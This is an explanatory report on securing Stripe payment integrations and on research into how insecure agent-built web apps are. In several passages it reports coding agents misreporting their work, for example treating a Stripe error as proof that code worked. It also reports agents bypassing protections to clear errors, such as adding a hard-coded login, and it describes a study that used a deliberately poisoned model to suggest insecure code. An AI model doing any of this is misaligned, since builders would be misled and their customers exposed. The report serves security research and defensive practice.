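The address that receives webhooks is public so that Stripe can reach it. Anyone else can send messages there too, and the address is often easy to guess. If the server acts on every message without checking who sent it, a stranger can send "member 214 has paid $49" and get a membership.

Stripe prevents this by signing its messages. Each webhook address has its own signing secret, which only Stripe and the app's server know. For every message, Stripe computes a hash of the text, the time of sending and the secret (using HMAC-SHA256) and sends the hash in a header. The server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and refuses the message if the results differ. A stranger can't compute the right hash without the secret, and altering one character of a genuine message changes the hash.

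The server also refuses messages more than five minutes old, so someone who copies a genuine message can't resend it after that. Kelly and Punjabi warn that setting this limit to zero turns the check off.

Kelly demonstrated the flaw on her example shop. She sent the webhook address a payment message with an obviously invalid signature, and the shop reported that it was shipping the order. She then added a few lines that pass the message, the header and the secret to Stripe's library. After that, the shop ignored the same forgery but still processed a genuine message.

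The attacker can also get Stripe to send the message for him. He opens his own Stripe account, pays himself, and tells Stripe to send the notice to the yoga app's address. The message comes from Stripe's computers, so a filter that admits only Stripe's network addresses lets it through. The signature check stops it, because Stripe signs it with the secret for the attacker's account, not the teacher's.

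Amazon's older system lacked this protection. It signed all its merchants' notices the same way, and NopCommerce checked the signature without checking who had received the money. A shopper could pay his own seller account and have Amazon send the signed notice to somebody else's store. Interspire's Amazon checkout didn't verify the signature.

Amazon's library had a different flaw. It checked each message's signature with whatever certificate the message linked to, so an attacker could sign a message himself and link to his own certificate. Amazon released corrected libraries 15 days after the report.

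Correct signature code can also reject genuine messages. The hash covers the exact text that Stripe sent, but many web frameworks convert an incoming message into another form before the app's code sees it. The hashes then don't match, and the teacher's test payment never activates her membership. The proper fix is to keep the original text for the check. Removing the check also makes the test payment work, and the teacher couldn't tell the two fixes apart.

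### Handling a message once

Stripe can send the same message more than once, for example when the app's server was slow to answer. *Stripe webhooks*, a guide by Hookdeck, which sells webhook tools, advises checking each message's ID before processing it. Stripe's documentation tells programmers to record each completed order and to make the function that delivers it idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

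Suppose the yoga app adds 30 days to Dana's membership whenever a payment message arrives. A duplicate gives her a free month, and she has no reason to report it. If the app instead sets her membership to end on the date to which she has paid, the duplicate changes nothing. A handler with the checks so far looks roughly like this:

```
on message at the webhook address:
    if the signature does not match: refuse
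    if message.id is in handled_messages: stop
    if message is "checkout completed"
       and its payment_status is "paid":
        member = number the server attached at checkout
        member.paid_until = end of the period paid for
    save message.id in handled_messages
```

The payment status matters because a customer can complete a checkout before the money arrives; some bank payments take days. The database should also save the message ID and the new date in a single step and refuse to store the same ID twice. Otherwise, two copies of a message arriving at the same moment can both pass the test on the third line.

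Requests from the app to Stripe need similar care. If the yoga app asks Stripe to start a subscription and the connection drops before the answer arrives, the server may try again and leave Dana with two subscriptions at $98 a month. The server can prevent this by sending the same label, called an idempotency key, with both attempts. Stripe then returns the original result instead of creating a second subscription. The teacher is more likely to learn about this error than about the free month, because Dana will complain about a double charge.

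Attackers can exploit repeated payment notices. Wang and colleagues obtained a genuine signed PayPal notice with an empty order number and sent it repeatedly to an Interspire store. When the number was missing, the store read it from a cookie, which the shopper controls. One payment therefore paid for any number of orders at the same price.

### The membership record

Once the server has verified the payment, it writes the result to the database, and every later request for a video depends on that entry. If members can edit the entry, they can bypass the earlier checks. This was the second flaw Palmer demonstrated on the Lovable-built site Linkable, when he added a record with its payment status already set to "paid". Only the server should be able to write the payment status, and it should do so only after receiving a message from Stripe or checking with Stripe.

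Access rules can also have gaps that customers can exploit without tampering. In *I vibe coded a SaaS*, the maker of a subscription app describes going through the upgrade page after a seven-day trial had expired and being offered another seven days free by Stripe. Any customer could keep getting free trials by cancelling and resubscribing. After the fix, the server checks for any earlier subscription, including cancelled ones, before it offers a trial. The maker found the problem by using the app as a returning customer would, and the yoga teacher could do the same if she thought of it.

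### After the first month

Many apps treat payment as a single event, but a subscription's status can change after the first payment. Stripe renews the subscription each month without the customer visiting the site, so the app can detect a renewal only through a webhook or by querying Stripe. Stripe's documentation lists recurring payments, bank confirmations and disputed charges among the events that webhooks report.

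| Event | What the yoga app should do | If the code ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal succeeds | Extend the membership by a month | A paying member may lose access |
| Renewal fails | Ask for a new card, allow a few days, then end access | The member watches free |
| Member cancels | End access when the paid period ends | She watches free after that date |
| Teacher refunds the latest payment | End access, and cancel the subscription if that is intended | She has both the money and the classes |
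| Bank reverses a disputed charge | Suspend access | She has both the money and the classes |

Refunding and cancelling are separate actions at Stripe, and the app has to respond to each. A refund returns the money but leaves the subscription running, so the member may be charged again next month. A cancellation stops future charges but doesn't by itself refund past ones.

The effect of leaving out one of these rows depends on how the app stores the entitlement. If the database holds "active: yes", a member keeps her access until some code changes it to "no". If it holds an end date that each payment moves forward, access stops by itself when the payments stop. With an end date, an agent that forgets to handle renewals locks out every paying member after a month, and the teacher hears about it the same day. A mid-month refund still needs its own code.

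Some declined cards work on a second attempt, and Stripe can retry them for a while, but others, such as expired cards, fail every time. The adviser on Stripe's blog describes an integration that kept resubmitting charges that could not succeed, which pushed its apparent approval rate down to 43% when the real rate was above 90%. Another integration refunded customers whose slower payments had not yet gone through, although the money arrived a day or two later.

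Large financial companies also make mistakes with reversed payments. In *Refunded but Rewarded*, Rashid and Rath (2026) bought and returned goods to see what happened to the cashback, using six US card accounts chosen because they already held them. One debit card programme never reclaimed it, so a customer could return everything and keep the reward. Two credit card programmes let customers redeem rewards before the refund cancelled them. The other three recovered the full amount, letting the reward balance fall below zero if necessary. These were rewards rather than memberships, but the same logic applies to a refunded yoga member.

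### What three flaws cost the teacher in a month

Suppose the yoga app starts the month with 100 members, who together owe $4,900. Five new people join by changing the price to $1, and another five join with forged payment notices. Five existing members' cards fail for good, and the app ignores the failures.

| Flaw | Loss in the month | What Stripe's dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| Price changed to $1 | 5 × $48 = $240 | Five payments of $1 |
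| Forged payment notice | 5 × $49 = $245 | Nothing |
| Failed renewal ignored | 5 × $49 = $245 | Five failed payments |

Stripe collects $4,660 before fees (95 × $49 plus 5 × $1). The app lists 110 active members, who would bring in $5,390 at full price, so the shortfall is $730. This is an upper limit on lost income, since people who cheat might not have joined at $49.

The teacher would notice the $1 payments if she read the list of charges, but the monthly total wouldn't alert her, because the five failed cards seem to explain its $240 drop. She would see those failures and probably assume that the five people had lost access. The dashboard shows charges but not who is watching videos, so the forged memberships don't appear there. To find them, she would have to compare the app's 110 active members with the 100 subscriptions that Stripe lists as paid, and she has no reason to think the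 numbers could differ.

Forged notices and changed prices cause losses only if somebody attacks a small yoga site, but cards expire at every subscription business, so failed renewals cause losses without an attacker. Those losses also build up. If five more cards fail each month and new members replace the people who stop paying, 60 people will be watching free in the twelfth month, and the site will lose $2,940 in that month alone.

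Wang and colleagues tried their attacks on real stores, placing at least eight orders with a lawyer's advice and taking care that no store lost money. Only one store, LuxePurses, noticed a problem, when it received $17.41 for a $27.15 order. The order was number 175, and the researchers suspect that someone at this small shop saw the difference by chance. Buy.com's customer service insisted that a $5.99 order had been paid for, even after the researchers wrote to explain that it hadn't.

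### Stripe's benchmark

The best-documented test of agents on payment code is one Stripe published in March 2026. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho) describes 11 environments, each a working codebase with databases, scripts and Stripe test keys. Some tasks involved only the server, such as moving data or updating an app to a new version of Stripe's software. Full-stack tasks also involved the pages customers see, and the agent had to use a browser. The "gym" sets were exercises on one Stripe product, such as subscriptions.

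All the models used the same software, which gave them a terminal, a browser and a tool for searching Stripe's documentation. Automated tests graded most of the work by sending requests to the finished app, clicking through its pages, or both. Some graders also inspected what the agent had created in Stripe. In one full-stack task, the agent replaced an old card form with Stripe's checkout page, made a test purchase and submitted the checkout's ID. The grader could then look for a matching successful payment in Stripe's test records.

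In Stripe's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of gym exercises. Stripe's team had expected the models to struggle with full-stack work and was surprised by how well they did. The best runs averaged 63 turns. In one gym exercise, agents had to work out the settings behind 20 ready-made checkout pages, and they got more than 80% right. One agent clicked through a page to find drop-down options that weren't visible at first.

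Most of the failures involved checking. In the update tasks, some agents tested their code with a customer ID that didn't exist. Stripe returned error 400 (invalid request), which shows only that it received and rejected the request, but the agents took the error as proof that the code worked. One wrote that the endpoint was "returning a proper Stripe error" and moved on. More successful runs created realistic test customers first. In the browser, one agent ran a command that combined several steps and selected the frame around the payment form, so the agent could no longer type in the form. It gave up, although reloading the page or clicking outside the frame would have fixed the problem.

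These scores measure whether an integration works. An app that reads the price from the browser or accepts forged webhooks would still pass a test that makes an honest purchase. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* quotes practitioners who say that many such evaluations miss idempotency, retries and authorization errors. The set-up was also easier than a builder's project, because payment specialists wrote the tasks and supplied the codebases. Liang and Ho themselves regard a mostly correct payment integration as a failure, so a score of 92% is further from acceptable than it looks.

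InfoQ was still reporting the original scores in July 2026, but the models tested are now old. Paddle (2026), another payment company, ran a newer benchmark on 24 July, testing 17 models on 10 tasks that included checkout, webhooks and subscription changes. The strongest group, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, met 97% of the criteria without help and 99% after loading Paddle's short guides. Smaller, cheaper models improved from 82% to 99%. Without the guides, the models overall did worst on the customer's billing page, at 86%, and on changing a subscription, at 87%.

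The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the rise from 92% to 97% doesn't measure progress. Paddle also has an interest in showing that its guides help, and it leaves crashed runs out of its averages. Still, current models can clearly connect an app to a payment provider. Paddle's tests check for correct methods, correct parameters and working code. Its results, like Stripe's, don't show whether a dishonest customer could get the product free.

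### Tests of abuse

No published test appears to have tried each of the payment attacks on a set of agent-built apps. The closest is Tenzai's, which covered tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Replit and Devin. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that Tenzai said attackers could trick the resulting sites into sending them money. The only payment-related counts SecurityWeek gives from the test are for negative orders and prices, and each is small because the test covered only five agents.

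A talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026) offers a likely reason for such results. Coding agents did well against attacks that have a standard defence, such as SQL injection, but poorly on authorization and business logic (the rules specific to one business). Stripe's library can check a webhook signature for any app, but it doesn't include an app's own rules, such as revoking a refunded member's access to videos or rejecting an order for a negative number of yoga mats.

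*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) tested 27 models and coding tools with prompts that didn't mention security, and found business logic flaws in 72.8% of 81 samples. The samples were not specifically about payments. The exact figure deserves little weight because automated detectors graded the samples, and such detectors are better at recognising a known dangerous command than a missing business rule.

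Audits of real apps don't isolate payment flaws either. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly deployed apps and sorted the flaws into general categories such as broken access control and injection. A membership status that users can edit would count as broken access control, and the totals wouldn't distinguish it from an exposed profile page.

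The missing test would not be hard to build, because Stripe's test mode moves no real money and each case has a definite right answer. A grader could change the price, send an unsigned notice, deliver a notice twice, make a renewal payment fail, and refund a payment, checking after each step whether the customer can still open the video.

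## How often agent-built apps are insecure, and why

Nobody has run that payment test on a large sample of apps. The best evidence about apps in use comes from Deng and colleagues and covers security flaws of every kind. They collected 9,041 agent-built apps from the code-sharing site GitHub, audited 200 of those that were live on the internet, and confirmed at least one flaw in 182 of them.

### An audit of 200 live apps

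Apps carry no label showing that an agent built them, so Deng and colleagues searched for traces that two tools leave in the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its settings in a folder named ".claude", and Lovable puts its name in a hidden tag on the page. The search found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials, undocumented projects and very small or very large ones. Because agents sign many of the changes they make, the researchers could then keep only projects where an agent had made the first change and at least 90% of all changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041.

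The median app has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and its first and last changes are about eight days apart. The researchers think careful human review before publication is unlikely at this pace, although they didn't ask the developers. About 96% of the projects are web apps, and the 200 audited apps are a random sample of the 984 web apps that had a working public address.

AI reviewers listed suspected flaws, and two of the researchers then checked the plausible ones against the code and the live site. They counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated 65.8% of them critical or high in severity. Half of the 182 affected apps had six or more flaws.

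Broken access control was the most common problem, with 339 flaws across 64% of the apps. About three-quarters of these flaws were in server code, where a check like the one on Dana's injury notes belongs. Authentication failures affected 51.5% of the apps. One audited app, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information and let outsiders take control of its server.

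Injection flaws affected 54%, even though all five coding tools in the login experiment protected their database queries. The category also includes any user text that reaches a page or a system command without being cleaned, and nearly half of the injection flaws were in browser code.

Small apps can be insecure too. Apps of up to 5,000 lines had 2.1 flaws on average, compared with 12.4 for apps above 20,000 lines, but the smaller apps had almost four times as many flaws per thousand lines. Only 15 of the 200 apps were in the smallest group, so its averages are rough.

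The 91% figure covers only public repositories and only two tools, so it leaves out every project that stays private or never leaves Lovable's platform. Claude Code runs in a programmer's command window, so some of the owners can probably read code, and the 90% rule measures only who wrote it. Results were similar for both tools, which is some reassurance. Publishing the code also creates flaws, because anyone can download a secret key or a backup file from a public repository. Most importantly, the researchers did not audit a matched set of human-written apps, so the figure can't show how much of the problem comes from using an agent.

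### Apps built for a test

Controlled tests remove some of these doubts, because the testers know which agent built each app and what they asked it to build. Tenzai, the security company that found shops accepting negative orders, had five agents each build the same three apps from identical prompts. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai counted 69 flaws in the 15 apps, or 4.6 per app. None of the apps had exploitable flaws that allowed SQL injection or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

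Authorization was much weaker. The agents handled basic rules but made mistakes when the rules became more complex, and improper authorization on requests to the server was among Tenzai's most common findings. All five agents also failed a test involving a feature in which the server fetches a web address for the user. An attacker could make the server fetch any address, which may include internal systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. Developers can easily leave protective measures such as limits on login attempts out of a prompt, and in almost all cases the agents had not tried to add any security controls. Tenzai sells the software it used to find these flaws, so it benefits from a high count, though its finding about SQL injection works against that interest.

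Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, looked more closely at login. They gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) six prompts in a row, covering login, file uploads, search, admin controls, webhooks and settings for publication. The prompts described the features without mentioning security. After 12 sessions, they ran 33 attack tests on the finished code. Both agents met about 84% of the main requirements.

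None of the 12 sessions produced code that limited login attempts, even after 20 wrong passwords in quick succession. In nine, the code accepted a one-character password, in some cases even though Claude Code had correctly installed a slow hashing function. Claude Code passed 80% of the webhook tests and Codex passed 90%.

The starting project mattered more than the choice of agent. Both agents scored above 90% on FastAPI, which has many checks built in, and around 74% on Next.js, which leaves more of them to the programmer. Ong and Vikati point out that large sites often limit login attempts in a separate service in front of the app. A builder who has just published an app may have no such service, or may not know whether the platform supplies one.

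A newer model still made serious mistakes on plain prompts. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 build six apps, including a blog, a shop and an admin dashboard, from descriptions that never mentioned security. Automated and manual testing confirmed 51 flaws, two critical and 11 high-severity. Many of the others were minor configuration problems, and some came from the identical container setup used for every app, so the 13 serious flaws are a better guide to the apps' security than the total.

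### Whether security has kept pace with ability

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to compare generations of models on the same tasks. They made each task from a repair that fixed a known security flaw in real open-source software. They went back to the version before the repair and deleted the faulty feature, which the agent is then asked to write again. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and a hidden set, taken from the original repair, checks whether the flaw has returned. The benchmark started with 200 tasks and now has 186.

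The best agent in the experiments, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a working feature for 57% of the requests and a working and secure one for 11.8%. One failure was in the function that checks passwords at login in Django, a popular web framework. For accounts with no usable password, the secure version does a dummy calculation so that every login attempt takes about the same time, but the agent's version returned an answer immediately. An attacker who times the responses can tell that such an account exists.

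Endor Labs, which markets a security tool for coding agents, runs the original 200 tasks on newer models but excludes from the score a few tasks whose tests depend on details nobody could guess. The figures below for older models come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). Those for newer models come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

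| Model and agent | Feature works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
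| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's models became far better at writing working features, but the share of those features that were secure barely changed. Security improved substantially only with Opus 5 and, in September 2026, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Even these models leave the original flaw, or a similar one, in more than half of their working features.

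A developer who accepts any feature that works may not be safer with the stronger model. Sonnet 4, the older model, produced a working but insecure feature for 39% of the requests, and Fable 5.1 did so for 50%. Sonnet 4's mistakes more often broke the feature, so the developer would have noticed them.

One of Fable 5.1's successes also involved login. The programmers of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, had once introduced a flaw that served its error log to anyone on the network. The model avoided this flaw by reading the project's login code before writing anything, finding that files served this way skip the login check, and sending the log through a route that requires login.

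These scores are somewhat uncertain because the original repairs are public, so a model may have memorised them. Endor Labs uses a language model to check for this and removes the solutions it judges to be memorised, which lowered Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%. It removed none from GPT-6 Astra. The two September posts give Fable 5.1 scores of 37.4% and 36.9%, a gap of about one task. Results also depend on the agent running the model. GPT-5.5 got 85% of features working in Cursor and 63% in Codex, though its security scores were nearly equal. Every agent was also told to follow good security practice, which a builder might not think to ask for.

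Results on *BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of smaller programs, have moved in the same direction. The model writes the server side of an app from scratch, and testers check that it works before attacking it. In the original runs, the best model wrote a correct program in 62% of cases, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes newer runs of 28 tasks each, without any security reminder. When the model was prompted directly, 17 of 26 working programs withstood the attacks. With a coding agent, the counts were 16 of 23 and 18 of 24. These rates range from 65% to 75%, up from about half in the original runs. The full benchmark has 392 tasks, however, and results from a run of only 28 can easily be off by ten points.

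*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (28 July 2026), a report by Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, found that models passed an average of 56% of the company's security tests, compared with 55% in its first report. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models designed for programming did no better than general ones.

This flat average is compatible with the rise on SusVibes because it covers models from many makers, including small ones, and Fable 5.1 came out five weeks after the report. Veracode also tests a bare model that can't run its code or look around a project. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for choosing sound encryption, but only 15% for cross-site scripting. Tenzai found no exploitable cross-site scripting in whole apps, probably because agents build apps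 on frameworks that disarm scripts automatically, while a model writing an isolated fragment has to add that protection itself.

### Why the rates differ

These tests found failure rates from a quarter to nine-tenths, and one older study found a lower rate. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran a static scanner, which searches code for known insecure patterns, over 7,703 files whose comments credited an AI tool. The scanner found no such patterns in 87.9% of the files. The files date from early 2024 and mostly came from ChatGPT, but their age explains only a small part of the difference.

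| What counts as one case | Who or what judged it | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A live app | AI reviewers, then two researchers | 91% |
| A working feature in a large project (Fable 5.1) | Tests from the original repair | 57% |
| One short coding task | A vendor's security tests | 44% |
| A small working server program | Real attacks | 25–35% |
| One file | A static scanner | 12% |

The reported rate of insecurity depends most on whether it is measured per file or per app. Suppose each file in an app has a 2.4% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. An app of 100 files, the median size in the audit, then has a 91% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). The rate per app matters more to someone whose data is in the app, because an attacker can pick the weakest file.

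The tasks also differ. SusVibes contains only features that human programmers once implemented insecurely, so its tasks are harder to write securely than ordinary ones. The yoga app needs a login page, some forms and a checkout, and very little of the compiler code or text processing that some SusVibes tasks involve. On the other hand, a benchmark task ends when the code is written. Jha and colleagues observe that most benchmarks still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions. Such benchmarks therefore leave out much of what an agent does for a builder, such as setting up the database, storing keys and publishing the app.

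Which flaws get counted depends partly on how the app is checked. A scanner looks for patterns in code, so it can't check rules specific to the app, such as that users may read their own injury notes but not anyone else's. A hidden test catches only the flaw its author had in mind, not other mistakes in the same feature. Human auditors can recognise a missing business rule, but they also decide what counts as a flaw, so a strict auditor will find more. None of the rates measures the chance that somebody will attack a particular app.

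### How human programmers compare

People write insecure code too, including the professionals behind the shops where Wang and colleagues were able to underpay in 2011. In the largest direct comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in open-source projects, had AI models write code from the description of each, and ran the same scanners on both versions. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java they had more security findings than the human versions, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, human code had more of the severe findings.

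The direction of the Python and Java result is fairly convincing because the functions in each pair do the same job. The result applies less well to a login system because the study compared single functions, and the human versions had often been repaired for years before the researchers collected them. The main models (from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) also wrote functions from a short description, without seeing the rest of the project. Improta and colleagues checked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third. However, they had chosen those tasks because they tend to cause trouble, and there is no human score for comparison.

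Older studies comparing AI assistants with human programmers have had mixed results. Andročec recounts three from 2023. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, while Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant had only a small effect on security in a low-level C task. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan tested GitHub Copilot on its own, in places where human developers had introduced known flaws. Copilot repeated the flaw in about a third of cases, and was not consistently worse than the human developers. The assistants in all three studies are now very old, and the people in them could program.

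Two other figures are easy to mistake for human baselines. Deng and colleagues cite OWASP's published rates for applications in general, including 3.74% for broken access control, against their own 64%. They warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ in scope and in how the testers searched. On SusVibes, the human programmers' first versions score zero for security because the researchers selected only features whose first version had a flaw. That zero doesn't show that an agent scoring 37% is better than a person, since a second group of programmers given the same requests would surely implement some of them securely.

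A fair test would give the yoga teacher's description to both agents and inexpensive freelance programmers, then have the same auditors examine the results without knowing which was which. No published study has done this for complete apps with login and payments. The evidence so far supports the claim that agent-built apps are often insecure, but not an estimate of how much worse they are than what the same person could have bought for a similar budget. In many cases, that budget would not have been enough to buy an app.

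### Eight ways the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues also examined what caused each of the 1,186 flaws. Two researchers read the faulty code, its change history and any nearby comments, described each cause in their own words, and then merged their descriptions into eight groups.

| How the flaw got in | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the security rule | 658 | 55.5% |
| A shortcut for a demonstration became part of the design | 174 | 14.7% |
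| A protection reached some of the code but not all of it | 110 | 9.3% |
| A repair weakened or bypassed a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| The agent left a safety step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| A task marked "to do" was still undone at publication | 50 | 4.2% |
| The code relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

**An unstated rule.** Suppose the yoga teacher asks the agent to let members enter a gift code for a free month. The agent could write this:

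```
on request "redeem gift code":
    gift = find the code in the gift_codes table
    if there is no such code: refuse
    add one month to member.paid_until
```

The teacher tries a code, gets her free month and is satisfied. But the app doesn't mark the code as used, so a member can enter it 12 times for a free year or post it online for everyone. The app doesn't limit guesses either, so a program can try codes until one works. The app does everything the teacher asked for, but she didn't say that a code should work only once because it seemed too obvious.

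Agents seem to leave out the same things repeatedly. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that a model tends to produce the same flaws whenever it builds the same feature, such as login or checkout, even if the type of app or the wording of the request changes.

**A login check left as a "to do".** One live app in the audit had a sign-in route that worked roughly like this:

```
on sign-in request with email and password:
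    user = find the user with this email address
    # TODO: check the password once the table has a column for it
    # for now, just log the user in
    log in as user
```

Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer, because the app didn't check passwords. The agent had left a note deferring the check, which was sensible at the time because the database had no place for passwords yet. The work then moved on to other features, and nothing made the agent return to the check. The login page still asked for a password, so the app's owner would see a normal login every time. The researchers found only 50 flaws of this kind, but they rated 90% of them critical or high severity.

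**Some fixes remove a protection.** In another project, the agent got around an error from Supabase's login service by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. That login stayed in place, so anyone who found the username and password could use it. In other cases in this group, the agent loosened a rule until a blocked request went through.

**A demo shortcut that ships.** One app held tokens that gave access to its users' accounts on another service. The agent stored them in the browser's local storage, which any script on the page can read. A function called "encrypt" processed the tokens first, but it only converted them to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A comment described this as suitable for a demonstration. Unlike with the unfinished password check, the agent planned no later step to replace the weak version.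 A builder who looked through the file would see the name "encrypt" and could assume the tokens were protected.

The four remaining groups have less to do with login pages but could affect any of them. In one project, the agent added a key check to a new set of server addresses but not to 11 older ones. In another, it saved copies of the database in the project folder and assumed that the user would keep them out of GitHub, but the user published them, exposing email addresses and password hashes. A third project called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling hid the failure, so the app went on storing secrets without effective encryption. In a fourth, the agent followed instructions in a file to disguise an OpenAI key by shifting its letters along the alphabet, which was meant to make it safe to publish.

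The 55.5% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the flaws. They could recognise a demo shortcut, a forgotten task or a bad instruction mainly when a comment or file mentioned it. Without such a trace, the same flaw would probably look like the result of a rule that nobody had stated. They acknowledge this for insecure instructions, which they could count only when the instruction survived in the project, and the same caution seems right for the other groups.

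### What better models could fix

In three of the groups, the agent failed to keep track of the project or to check facts about it. These groups are protections that reached only part of the code, forgotten tasks and non-existent functions, and they contain 173 flaws (14.6%). The agent had everything it needed to avoid them. Models that read more of a project before they finish should make fewer of these mistakes. Even with current models, searching the code for "TODO" before publication can catch some forgotten tasks.

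The demo shortcuts and harmful repairs make up another 274 flaws (23.1%). In these cases the agent often had the relevant knowledge, as comments beside the code show, but chose a result that worked immediately. Better training could change that preference, but users' requests also encourage it. A builder who writes "it still says access denied, please fix it" is asking for the message to disappear. Greater ability alone may not be enough. When Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of the flaws, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models they tried reintroduced them about as often as the mid-range one.

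The researchers don't divide the 658 unstated rules further, but some apply to practically every app, such as hashing passwords, slowing down repeated guesses and checking who owns a record before sending it. No user should need to ask for these, and the high scores on SQL injection suggest that models can learn such habits when the right method is always the same. Similarly, the platform could do most of the steps that agents leave to the user, such as keeping backups out of a public repository.

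Other rules depend on facts about the business that aren't in the request. The yoga teacher may want substitute instructors to see injury notes only for the classes they teach. She may let refunded members keep watching until the end of the month or cut them off the same day. A gift code might be meant for one person or printed on a flyer for the whole town. A stronger model can guess what most yoga teachers would want, but it still has to get this teacher's preferences from her.

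## What builders notice when they look at the code

A builder could still add a missing rule after the agent has finished, by looking at the result and noticing what is wrong. To do that, the yoga teacher would have to think of security without a reminder, understand the code, find the flaw when she looked for it, and judge correctly whether the finished app was safe. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Researchers have tested all four, but nearly always on people who can program.

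### Thinking of security without a reminder

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose a task (adding a feature, starting a project or fixing a bug), and the task descriptions didn't mention security. Although the engineers had just discussed security, none of them included a security requirement in their first prompt. One passage of the paper gives the number who left it out as 12 of 14, so two may have included one.

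In one session, the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's number from the request instead of the login session, so any user could rewrite anyone's profile. The engineer immediately spotted the flaw, which is the same missing ownership check as in the yoga app. Another engineer fixed a file-upload bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. It mentioned floods of malicious requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. Nobody else caught a problem that the task hadn't pointed out. Neither years of experience nor when in their careers people first encountered AI tools predicted who would do well, although a group of 14 is too small to reveal a modest effect.

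Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, measured how much difference a single sentence in the instructions makes. They hired 80 freelance developers, with nine years' experience on average, to write the sign-up code for a university social network. They randomly assigned them to four groups of 20 and varied the instructions between groups.

| Extra instruction | First version stored readable passwords |
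|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 |
| Store the password securely | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 |

The paper's text gives seven for the last group, but its list of submissions shows six, which fits the stated total of 41. Most of these developers evidently knew that passwords need protection, because most of those who were asked in one sentence to protect them did so. Without the request, they wrote code that did only what the task described.

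In a smaller lab study in the same paper, some of the 21 computer science students passed over security advice. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got several suggestions, including bcrypt, a slow hashing function. The student used all of them except bcrypt. Two others, who unlike the first had the security instruction, tried to add bcrypt, ran into errors importing it, and asked ChatGPT for something that needed no extra library. Both ended up with a single round of SHA-256, a fast hash, and one used no salt.

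These sessions took place in 2023 and 2024. Most of the tools in Singh and colleagues' login experiment have since used slow hashing without being asked, so a builder is now less likely to meet this flaw. The finding that people leave out what nobody asked for doesn't depend on which model they used.

Distrust of AI code didn't help much either. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) had 61 students in a university security class complete two short Python tasks with a poisoned AI model, one the researchers had trained to suggest insecure code. The students didn't know this, and the tasks didn't mention security. For the first task, encrypting some text, the model suggested ECB, a method that encrypts identical blocks of text identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. For the second, running a system command, it suggested a setting that lets an attacker who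 controls part of the input add commands.

In the first task, 58 of the 61 students submitted code with the planted flaw, an insecure encryption method. In the second, 60 submitted code with the planted flaw. Before the tasks, 31 students had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. The other three were the only students to avoid it. Two had named a secure method in their prompts, and one had replaced the model's suggestion. That last student was also the only one to remove the flaw in the second task.

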